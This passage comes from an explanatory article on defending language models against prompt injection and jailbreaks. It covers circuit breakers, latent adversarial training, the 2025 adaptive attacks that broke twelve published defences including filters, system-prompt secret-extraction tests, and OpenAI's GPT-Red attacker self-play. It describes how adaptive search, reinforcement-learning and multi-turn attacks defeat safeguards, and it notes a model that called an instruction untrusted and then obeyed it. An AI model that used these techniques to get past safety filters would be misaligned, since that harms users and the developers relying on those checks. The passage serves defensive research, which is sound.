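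Li and colleagues did not test Meta-SecAlign, whose training varies the position of injections to prevent this shortcut. Placing them at either end of the data could still have taught the model to distrust both ends and trust the middle. Chen and colleagues checked for this with about 11,000 news articles that had between two and ten injections blended into the text. The undefended Llama 3.3 70B followed the injections in 52.9% of cases, and Meta-SecAlign in none. The researchers also asked both models to rephrase commands without carrying them out. The undefended model did this correctly 19.8% of the time and Meta-SecAlign 78.9%. A rule based on position alone would not explain why Meta-SecAlign is so much better at treating a command as text to work on.

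## Circuit breakers: training that disrupts harmful internal states

SecAlign doesn't protect against jailbreaks. Developers defend against those mostly with refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. But a refusal-trained model can usually still write the harmful answer, so an attacker only needs a request that the model doesn't refuse. Adversarial training adds known attacks to the training data, but it often does little against other kinds of attacks.

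*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence that targets the harmful answer instead of the request. While a model writes such an answer, its activations (the numbers it computes at each layer) pass through certain states. A circuit breaker is a change to the model's weights that disrupts those states, so that the model can't complete the answer. People can ask for the same dangerous instructions in countless ways, but Zou and colleagues argue that the internal state that produces the instructions doesn't depend on how the attacker asked, in which case the defence doesn't need to recognise the attack.

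### How the training works

The main version of the method, representation rerouting, needs two sets of examples. The harmful set contains dangerous requests and answers, which the researchers generated with an uncensored language model. The harmless set contains ordinary conversations and innocent questions that sound dangerous. Llama 3 already refused many harmful requests, so for that model they added refusals to the harmless set to preserve this behaviour. In the harmful set, they also included answers without the requests that led to them, because the requests might have put the model in the state that leads to a refusal, and the training needs the state that goes with complying.

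Training uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen. The other has small sets of trainable weights, called adapters, in its first 21 layers. Both copies read the same example, and the training program compares their activations at layers 10 and 20. Write $h$ for the frozen copy's vector and $h'$ for the trained copy's. For a harmful example, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{h\cdot h'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert}\right).$$

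The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Training turns $h'$ away from its original direction, and the maximum with zero removes any incentive to go past a right angle. For a harmless example, the loss is the distance between the two vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}=\lVert h-h'\rVert.$$

Real activation vectors have thousands of components, but two are enough to show how the terms behave. The table uses $h=(3,4)$, which has length 5.

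| Trained copy's vector $h'$ | Loss if the example is harmful | Loss if the example is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 25/25 = 1 | 0 |
| (4, 3) | 24/25 = 0.96 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| (4, −3) | 0/25 = 0 | √50 ≈ 7.07 |
| (6, 8) | 50/50 = 1 | 5 |

Both copies start in the first row. Moving to (4, −3) is ideal for a harmful example but heavily penalized for a harmless one. Making the vector longer, as in the last row, doesn't help with a harmful example because only the direction counts.

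At step $t$ out of $T$, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}},$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant, 10 for Llama 3 and 5 for Mistral. Early training therefore concentrates on disrupting harmful states, and by the last step the two terms have equal weight. Halfway through, with $\alpha=10$, a harmful and a harmless example that both sat in the table's second row would give a loss of $7.5\times0.96+2.5\times1.41\approx10.7$. The whole process took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one data-centre graphics processor.

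The right-angle loss doesn't specify what should replace the harmful state, and the model produces nonsense or a refusal. In one test, Zou and colleagues supplied the opening words of a harmful answer, and the two copies' activations diverged sharply from layer 10 onwards, before the model had generated any words. They also tried pushing activations towards a fixed random direction, but that training failed to converge.

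### The 2024 results

Zou and colleagues tested two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on HarmBench, a benchmark that combines harmful requests with many kinds of attack. The attack success rate is the share of requests that got a harmful answer. A trained classifier labeled the answers, and the researchers checked its labels by hand. For comparison, they included R2D2, a Mistral model adversarially trained against GCG, the white-box attack from the previous section.

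| 2024 results | Mistral | Mistral, R2D2 | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama 3 | Llama 3, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, average | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR (a language model revises the attack) | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Attack on the input vectors | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
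| MT-Bench, conversation quality out of 10 | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.0% | 10.6% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

The average covers nine attacks and the plain requests without any attack. R2D2 did slightly better than circuit breakers against GCG, the attack used in its training, but much worse against PAIR. This is what we would expect if circuit breakers depend less on training against the specific attack. Circuit breakers barely changed the benchmark scores, but Llama 3 refused almost three times as many harmless requests as before.

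The method also worked on a vision-language model and on agents. The vision-language model complied with 14.3% of harmful prompts, down from 91.0%, when shown images optimised to draw out harmful answers. In the agent test, the researchers sent 100 requests for harmful actions to Llama 3 and forced it to begin each response with a tool call. Compliance fell from 82% to 14%, and the score on a benchmark of ordinary tool use rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0.

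Zou and colleagues claim protection only in single-turn conversations and only against content that a model should never produce. The method probably does little against indirect prompt injections, which often call for an action that is unobjectionable in itself, such as sending an email to the wrong address. They also trained separate models on six categories of harm and found that protection depended on how close the tested category was to the training data. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, protected against other categories better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. None of the attacks they tested was designed to defeat circuit breakers, and attackers who later adapted to the defence did far better, as a section below describes. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) still describes the evidence for the method as limited to selected models and attack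 settings.

### Perturbing activations during training

Latent adversarial training also works on activations, but it uses them to make training harder. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into a first part $f$, which turns a prompt $x$ into activations, and a second part $g$, which turns activations into an answer. For each harmful prompt, an optimiser finds the small change $\delta$ to the activations that does most to make the model give the harmful answer $\tilde{y}$. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the harmless answer $y$ anyway:

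$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\,y\big),\qquad \delta^*=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde{y}\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model gives the stated answer a high probability, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. Unlike circuit breakers, which pick out a harmful direction in advance, this method uses the optimiser to find a new one each time. On Llama 3 8B, Sheshadri and colleagues combined it with a similar method that perturbs the input vectors. Compared with refusal training alone, PAIR's success rate fell from 14.3% to 3.3% and GCG's from 3.9% to 0.9%, while accuracy on the MMLU exam questions fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. They used a different automated judge from HarmBench's, so these rates don't show which method is stronger. The combined training needed about nine times as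 much computation as refusal training, compared with more than 6,500 times for R2D2 on Llama 2. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes a version that needs less computation, but tests it only on models that classify text.

Training a model on its answers can protect it better than intervening on its internals. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared direct preference optimisation, the method behind SecAlign, with three kinds of steering, which alter a model's activations while it runs, using the same amount of safety data for each. Averaged over three models, one jailbreak succeeded 41.1% of the time with no added defence, 30.8% with the best steering method and 2.7% with preference training. The protection from preference training was fragile, though, and the rate rose to 43.6% after further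 fine-tuning on harmless data. The study did not test circuit breakers, which change the weights and may behave differently.

### Does harm have a stable internal signature?

Circuit breakers rely on the assumption that a model's activations are different when it writes something harmful, and much the same whichever attack caused it to. The training set then only has to cover harmful answers. If an attacker can get the same answer through a different internal state, the circuit breaker may not stop it.

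Some later work supports the assumption. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified the individual weights that contribute most to harmful answers, excluded those that also matter for harmless tasks, and set the remaining harmful ones to zero. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion) sharply reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks. Weights identified from one category of harm, such as malware, also mattered for unrelated ones, such as hate speech. The models largely kept their general abilities but refused more harmless requests.

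This suggests that harmful answers share some internal mechanisms, at least in models with safety training. Orgad and colleagues found that harmful behaviour was much less separable in models without it, including a version of Mistral 7B. Circuit breakers had worked well on a Mistral model in 2024, so they may not need harm to be separable at the level of individual weights. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the behaviour, which shows that the knowledge behind the answers survived the removal.

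Evidence from activations is harder to interpret. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that in four families of models, activations for harmful prompts move steadily towards a learned "harm direction" through the middle layers, while those for harmless prompts don't. The pattern held across types of harm and across paraphrases. However, the measurements come from the last token of each prompt, so they may partly reflect how the test prompts happen to end. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harm direction at the last token of each instruction in 75 training runs, and in 71 of them the token itself explained the readings. *False Sense of Security* (2025) also casts doubt on evidence from activations. Its classifiers used activations to recognise harmful inputs with over 98% accuracy on familiar data, but lost between 15 and 99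 percentage points on new data.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption most directly in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They attacked the original Llama 3 circuit-breaker model with conversations that approach a harmful goal gradually. An attacking language model made 20 attempts at each of ten goals, and an automated judge counted 54.2% of the attempts as successful, only slightly below the rate for Llama 3 without circuit breakers.

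This contrasts sharply with the 3.8% average from 2024, but the two tests used different requests and judges. In *SoK*, a large comparison of attacks and defences, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the measured success rate for identical outputs depended on what the judge was told to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues found their automated judge unreliable in places and carried out five attacks by hand for closer study. Still, differences in measurement probably don't explain the whole gap. PAIR also revises its attempts, but in single-turn tests it succeeded only 7.5% of the time against the same defence.

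Their closer study suggests an explanation. They kept the final harmful answer identical and varied how much of the preceding conversation the model was given. They then applied a classifier trained on activations from single-turn exchanges, which was 99.9% accurate on new single-turn exchanges. It generally labelled fewer tokens in the final answer harmful as more of the conversation was included. With the full conversation, the activations were closer to those of harmless answers. The same harmful words can therefore accompany quite different internal states, and the circuit-breaker training had covered only some of them. This evidence comes from five conversations, one type of attack and two versions of one model.

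*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) seems to contradict Bullwinkel and colleagues. It reports that, across three models and three types of multi-turn attack, harm became easier to read from the activations as the conversations went on. But Husieva and Alvarez looked for harm in the attacker's messages, using directions computed from multi-turn conversations, while Bullwinkel and colleagues looked at the model's answers with a classifier trained on single turns. The directions also differed between types of attack, and those for one type had little in common with those for the other two. The two results could both hold if models represent harm in long conversations in places that single-turn training misses.

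The direction also depends on the kind of harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found different directions for different categories of risk, with a clearer separation in newer models. This fits the 2024 finding that circuit breakers protected best against harms close to their training data. Developers could presumably add multi-turn conversations and more categories to the harmful set, but the defence would then again depend on anticipating the attack, which circuit breakers were meant to avoid.

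*HARC* (2026) uses the same internal signals differently, training the model to link its directions for harmfulness and refusal so that representing a request as harmful leads to a refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, these directions diverge most in the late layers, so a jailbreak may suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. HARC still needs a direction that represents harm, so it probably has the same difficulty with attacks that produce unfamiliar states.

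## The 2025 adaptive test of twelve published defences

Circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign all did well in their own developers' tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested these three and nine other published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The fourteen researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich and elsewhere. Two of them had worked on defences in the test, StruQ and prompt sandwiching.

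### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

Developers had mostly tested such defences on attacks copied from earlier papers, or with a general-purpose attack program on a small budget. Many defences also learn from examples of known attacks, so testing them on similar attacks mainly shows that the training worked on familiar cases. That would still have some value in most uses of machine learning, but in security, an attacker whose familiar attacks fail will try others.

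A fixed list of attacks can also make a useless defence look perfect. The standard attack template in the AgentDojo benchmark never succeeded when Nasr and colleagues ran it on GPT-5 Mini with no defence in place. Any defence added to that model, including one that did nothing, would have shown a 0% attack success rate. An adaptive attacker succeeded against the same undefended model in 75% of cases.

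Researchers had already learned this lesson with image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a classifier mislabel it. Leading conferences published many defences against adversarial examples, and other researchers regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. Classifiers trained on a fixed set of altered images quickly failed against new alterations. Searching for the most damaging alteration afresh at each training step did help, but only against the kinds of alteration included in the search. Adding a second network to detect altered images failed too, because an attacker could fool both networks at once.

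Short programs that need little compute find attacks on image classifiers more reliably than people do. Automated attacks on language models, however, are slow and unreliable, and skilled people often outperform them. Withstanding an automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of security for a language model than for an image classifier.

### The defences and the attackers

The twelve defences belong to four families. Three of the defences work through the prompt. Spotlighting marks text so the model can tell trusted parts from untrusted ones, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage that a program has optimised to prevent jailbreaks. The training family consists of circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign.

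Four more are filter models: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. A filter model is a separate classifier that checks the text going into or out of the main model and blocks whatever it labels as an attack. Developers like filters because they can add one without changing the main model. Model Armor is proprietary, but the other three are small BERT-type language models fine-tuned on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks.

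The last two, DataSentinel and MELON, rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. DataSentinel gives a detector model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails, the text has probably diverted it, so DataSentinel flags the text. Its developers trained the detector against simulated attackers to make it more sensitive. MELON runs the agent twice on the same tool results, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless stand-in task. A tool call that appears in both runs can't have come from the user's request, so MELON attributes it to an injection.

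The attackers all followed the same loop of proposing an attack, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and revising them. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- In the gradient attack, which they used only on RPO, they ran GCG, the white-box method from earlier sections.
- In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model had five tries per session against the defended system, and training strengthened whatever had scored well.
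- In the search attack, a language model revised earlier attempts with the help of a second model's comments and scores, up to 800 tries per case.
- In the human attack, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges and could watch the agent's tool calls as it responded.

For each defence, the researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to work. They set generous budgets to test whether a defence could be broken at all, and they argue that a day on a GPU cluster shouldn't count as a serious obstacle. They checked successful attacks by hand to rule out reward hacking.

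### What the attackers achieved

The reinforcement learning attack succeeded against RPO 98% of the time, and the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time. The table covers the other eleven defences. Figures marked "developers" come from the defence's original developers. Figures marked "rerun" come from Nasr and colleagues, who ran AgentDojo's standard template on an agent using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The adaptive figures in the "rerun" rows come from the same agent.

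| Defence | Family | Earlier attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% (rerun) | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompting | 21% (rerun) | 95% |
| Circuit breakers | Training | 3.8% and 9.8% on two models (developers) | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | under 2%, hand-written attacks (developers) | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 2% (developers) | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% (rerun) | 90% |
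| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% (rerun) | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% (rerun) | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% (rerun) | 90% |
| DataSentinel | Secret knowledge | almost no missed attacks (developers) | over 80% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% (rerun) | 89% |

As Nasr and colleagues point out, these rates can't be used to rank the defences. They followed each defence's own evaluation where they could, so the rates measure different things. For circuit breakers, the rate is the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. For StruQ, the attacker only had to make the model produce a set phrase. For the defences on AgentDojo, it is the share of 80 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's task within 800 tries. For DataSentinel, it is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task. The attackers' knowledge also varied. Against filters, the search had access to the filter's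 verdict and confidence score. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

PIGuard's 71% looks like the best result on AgentDojo, but the filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. A filter that blocks so much harmless text will also stop some attacks by accident, and nobody knows whether PIGuard would keep its advantage at a false-positive rate that users would accept. The two prompting defences had almost no effect on the Gemini agent's utility or on the search's success rate, which was 100% against the undefended agent.

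The underlying model mattered about as much as the defence. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 47% of cases with spotlighting, 49% with PIGuard and 81% with Protect AI, compared with 75% for the undefended model. With only 80 cases, a gap of a few points could easily be chance, but the drop from 75% to 47% probably isn't. Nasr and colleagues expected a bigger search budget to raise the success rate on GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

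As a group, people did better than the search program. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison is uneven because it sets hundreds of people against a single run of the program. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% of them, and the search beat the other two. Most human attempts failed, and a defence could make failure more common. In MELON's challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without the defence, and 0.4% succeeded with it. On GPT-5, MELON made no consistent difference.

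The study therefore shows that none of the twelve defences stops a determined attacker, at least on the models and tasks tested. Some may still be worth using. Nasr and colleagues call filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, provided nobody relies on them alone.

### The gap in later tests

Researchers still publish results from tests that use fixed attacks. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted attacks from a catalogue of 56 scenarios in the files, messages and program output that an agent reads while it works. Adding instructions to the prompt cut the attacks' average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on a set of especially vulnerable cases. That is a large improvement, but the added instructions belong to the same family of defences as spotlighting, and the attacks were not adapted to them.

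He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They tested defences from all four families on two small open models. For each defence, they recorded the highest success rate of any fixed attack and the highest of any of six adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, these rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 points, so the mean gap across the two models was about 16 points.

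The static and adaptive rates come from different sets of cases. He and colleagues measured the static rates on 420 cases but ran the more resource-intensive adaptive attacks on only 40, chosen because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them. This choice probably widened the gap between the rates. Comparing defended and undefended models under the same attacks avoids the problem. On Qwen3-4B, fixed attacks succeeded an average of 33.3% of the time against the undefended model and 3.3% with PIGuard. Adaptive attacks succeeded 32.1% of the time against the undefended model and 33.8% with PIGuard, so PIGuard gave no benefit against them. Meta-SecAlign kept part of its benefit, with adaptive attacks succeeding an average of 12.5% of the time. That is far below the 96% in the 2025 test, which used a different model and reported only the search attack.

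He and colleagues argue that these defences fail because they judge whether a piece of text looks like an attack, and an attacker can change how it looks. Their defence, RETA, trains the agent to check whether its next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker can't alter. In a small test by its developers, none of the six attacks succeeded against RETA in more than 3 of 40 cases (7.5%). In some of the failures, the model wrote that an instruction was untrusted and then carried it out.

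### The output check that never leaked

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower problem. They put three secrets, including a login token and a database ID, into the system prompt of a Gemini 2.5 Pro assistant with its safety filters off. A second copy of Gemini tried to extract them with ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds, basing later attacks on what had worked before. A program scored each response from 0 to 1, adding 0.30 for every complete secret and smaller amounts for the assistant's name or passages from its instructions.

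After 25 rounds, most of the nine set-ups looked fairly strong, but every individual defence that depended on a model eventually reached a score of 0.9 or more. The two-part input screen, which combined fixed patterns with a model-based classifier, failed in round 39, and security rules in the prompt failed in round 49. Marking the user's text as data lasted until round 84. An instruction hierarchy lasted until round 247, but this version was only a set of priority labels in the prompt, without the training that OpenAI uses. Prompt sandwiching lasted longest. Its worst score in the first 25 rounds was 0.05, but it failed in round 277. The score usually stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped in a single round, so a short test would not have revealed the weakness.

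The only two set-ups that never leaked had an output check, which is ordinary code that blocks any response containing a piece of the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report zero leaks in 15,000 attacks, but they describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which total 30,000. The 15,000 may be the count for each set-up.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the output check and the scoring program both look for exact strings from the system prompt. The check therefore blocks nearly everything the program would count as a leak. Both would miss a secret that was reworded or disguised, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment can't show how often such leaks occurred. The other defences also performed better than the paper's conclusion suggests. When the researchers combined every defence except the output check, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none scored above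 0.10. A complete secret scores 0.30, so no attack in that run extracted one in a form the program could recognise.

Most of the team works for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing, and the abstract recommends keeping sensitive AI systems internal until "tools like Swept AI" have verified their defences. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it is a reason to have them repeated independently. A larger limit is that the harm tested was the leak of an embedded secret, an exact string that code can search for, whereas most harms have no fixed wording. Even secrets can be protected more simply by leaving them out of the prompt, as Deep and colleagues also recommend.

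### Can a model be the security boundary?

A security boundary is the point in a system that an attacker must not be able to cross. Deep and colleagues argue that the model can't be that point because it is the component under attack, and they want ordinary code to enforce every boundary. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang take a similar view of trained and prompted defences, which they say "remain statistical". A prompt may label a retrieved document as untrusted, but the surrounding system should also make it impossible for that document to change tool permissions or erase logs.

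*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, no program that rewrites inputs before they reach a model can make every output safe while leaving harmless inputs usable. The result doesn't rule out training the model itself as a defence.

The best evidence for training comes from the Berkeley group behind StruQ and SecAlign. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, accept that adaptive attacks broke Meta-SecAlign and trace this partly to its loss. As an earlier section explained, that loss measures how far each answer's probability has moved from a reference model's. The reference model reads the same attacked input, and since it has no defence, it already leans towards the attacker's answer. SecPO gives the reference model the clean input instead:

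$$r(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{attacked}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x_{\text{clean}})}.$$

The earlier example of the omelette recipe and the question about yoga shows the effect. After some training, the recipe had a probability of 0.04 and the yoga answer 0.01. The reference model, reading the attacked input, had given them 0.02 and 0.08, so the loss was already down to 0.564. Suppose that on the clean input the reference model gives the recipe 0.08 and the yoga answer only 0.001. Against that standard the trained model still looks poor. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss is

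$$-\log\sigma\big(0.1\,(\log 0.5-\log 10)\big)\approx 0.854,$$

and the next training step pushes about a third harder in the same direction.

The other change follows the lesson from image classifiers. During the training of Llama 3.1 8B, an automated attacker makes 240 attempts on each example against the current version of the model, and the model trains on the strongest attempt. Chen and colleagues then reused the saved attacks to train the larger Qwen3.6 27B instead of running a new search.

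They tested the Qwen model with the search attack from the 2025 study, again on 80 AgentDojo cases with up to 800 attempts each. Sitawarin, who built that attack, also co-wrote the SecPO paper. The attack succeeded in 81.3% of cases against the undefended model, 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against SecPO. The SecPO model's utility was about the same as the undefended model's. In a separate test, fixed attacks whose injected instruction closely resembled the user's task succeeded 12.3% of the time against SecPO and 55.1% against Meta-SecAlign.

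These results come from the developers, and they don't measure the model alone, because the AgentDojo runs also repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. Like Meta-SecAlign, SecPO relies on the application to label untrusted text correctly. Still, the fall from 78.8% to 8.8% under the same attack is strong evidence that training can do better than the 2025 results.

The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. An 8.8% rate means the attacker won 7 of 80 cases, which would be unacceptable for a component that alone decides whether a payment goes out. Chen and colleagues present SecPO as something to combine with controls outside the model. But code can only enforce what someone can specify. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their test because the attacks were certain to fail in most of their scenarios, but they note the same losses of flexibility and utility as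 the first section. Where a rule can describe the harm, the case for putting the boundary in code is very strong. Elsewhere a learned defence may be the only one available, and it makes more sense to ask how much effort an attack takes and how much damage a successful one does.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a defence withstands $n$ attacks without a single failure, and each attack had the same independent probability $p$ of succeeding. The chance of seeing no success is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5%:

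$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the rule of three, zero successes in 1,000 attempts put the success rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The 629 failed attacks on CaMeL give an upper bound of about 0.5%, and 15,000 failed attacks on the coded output check give 0.02%.

The bound applies to a single attempt, but attackers can make many. If the success rate were 0.3%, another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of including at least one success, so a clean result doesn't show that a defence would survive a second attack of the same size. None of AgentDojo's 949 fixed attacks succeeded against SecPO, which gives a bound of about 0.3% per attempt, yet the adaptive attacker with 800 attempts per case succeeded in 8.8% of cases.

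The bound also holds only for attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026), an independent developer's evaluation of his own software, gives a small example. One of his detectors caught 19 of 20 attacks, a result compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 22%. That bound no longer applied when he adapted the attacks to the detector, which then missed all 20.

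Munirathinam also ran his full set of detectors on 20 attacks adapted to a different detector in the set, and it caught all 20. By the exact formula, the upper bound on the miss rate is still about 14%. Because he had adapted the attacks to a single detector, the bound doesn't cover an attacker who adapts to the whole set. Attempts in adaptive tests also aren't independent, since each builds on the last. In the experiment with prompt sandwiching, the first 250 attacks extracted no secret, but they gave the attacker information that it used in later rounds.

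## GPT-Red: training against an automated attacker

SecPO withstood adaptive attacks partly because its developers generated new attacks against the model as it trained. OpenAI has applied the same idea on a much larger scale. In July 2026 it described training a language model, GPT-Red, to attack other models, and then using those attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red automates red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system before release, which developers have long paid people to do. People are slow, and their attacks are too few and too similar to train a model on.

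### Adversarial training as a minimax problem

A formula states the aim of adversarial training. Let $x$ be a legitimate task, $y$ the right behaviour, and $A(x)$ the set of attacks that the attacker is able to carry out on that task. The loss $L$ is high when the model, with weights $\theta$, behaves badly. The developer wants to solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{a\in A(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x,a),\,y\big)\right].$$

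The formula reads from the inside out. For each task, the attacker picks the attack $a$ that makes the current model behave worst. The developer then adjusts the weights to reduce this worst-case loss, averaged over tasks ($\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average).

The worst attack depends on the weights, so it changes as the model trains. Suppose an attacker had only three attacks to choose from, with these success rates:

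| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 25% | 10% | 60% |
| After training on A | 2% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| After training on A and B | 2% | 3% | 20% | 20% |

A developer who tested only attack A would see a success rate of 2% in the second row, while an attacker free to choose would succeed 30% of the time. To notice this, the developer has to search for attacks again after each round of training. Skipping that search is one reason defences trained on fixed sets of attacks did so badly in the 2025 test.

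Nobody can compute the maximum for a real language model, because there are too many possible texts. Training has to use the best attack a search can find, which may be much weaker than the best attack that exists. If the search is weak, the training loss can approach zero while stronger attacks still work. OpenAI's earlier hierarchy training searched for new attacks against the current model, but its attacker never improved. For GPT-Red, OpenAI trained the attacker too.

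*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) compared defenders trained against three kinds of attacker: an ordinary language model, the same model allowed to try its attacks on the defender first, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. The defenders that trained alongside their attacker became robust fastest and ended up the most robust on direct injections they hadn't seen in training.

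### Self-play between an attacker and several defenders

Training in which models improve by competing with each other is called self-play. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning with about as much computation as it spends on that stage for a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest safety training run that anyone has documented. A round of self-play goes roughly as follows:

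1. The training program picks a task, a defender, a place where the attack may go, and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking simulated private data or deleting files.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack and tries it on the defender. It sees how the defender responded, often with the probabilities of the tokens in the response, and can revise the attack and try again.
3. GPT-Red submits one final attack. A mixture of ordinary code and language models checks that the attack stays within the rules, and an invalid attack earns nothing.
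4. The program inserts the final attack into the task, and the defender carries on from there.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models according to their rewards.

In an indirect injection task, GPT-Red is rewarded if a valid attack achieves its goal. The defender is rewarded only if it resists the attack and completes the user's task, so neither model is rewarded if the defender abandons the task because a document looks suspicious. In direct injection tasks, a program checks whether the response broke a higher-ranked instruction, and the rewards are usually zero-sum. For jailbreaks, a scoring guide measures how close the response came to the most harmful possible answer. GPT-Red is trained to raise that score and the defender is trained to lower it.

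Each task also has a threat model, which states what the attacker controls. GPT-Red can't rewrite everything the defender reads, because a real attacker couldn't either.

| Setting | What GPT-Red may change |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | The text of one website |
| Connected services, such as email and calendars | One result, such as the body of an email |
| A developer's own tools | The output of one tool |
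| Coding | Selected local files, or one tool result |
| Using a computer through screenshots | A fixed region of a page, such as a banner advert |
| Documents and search results with images | One image |
| Direct injection | One lower-ranked message |

Privileged files, such as a user's standing instructions to a coding agent, are off limits to GPT-Red. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original content that its attack will replace. It has black-box access to the defender and can query it a limited number of times. It also receives token probabilities, which many real attackers would not get, so in this respect training is harder on the defender than ordinary use.

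OpenAI made most of these tasks by adding a place for an attack to ordinary training tasks. It can therefore produce attacks on new kinds of work as it trains its models to do them.

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks and repeated it, a failure called mode collapse. OpenAI addressed this by using many defenders with different weaknesses. In one run against nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to each. When OpenAI kept the defenders fixed and trained only the attacker, the resulting attackers did well mainly against the defenders they had trained on, and they were more prone to mode collapse than when the defenders were trained too.

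### How OpenAI used the attacks to train GPT-5.6

After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate prompt injections and added them to GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. The published account suggests that GPT-5.6 trained on the finished attacker's output and did not take part in the self-play. If so, the attacker and the production model adapt to each other mostly from one generation to the next. OpenAI had trained several earlier GPT-5 models on attacks from weaker versions of GPT-Red.

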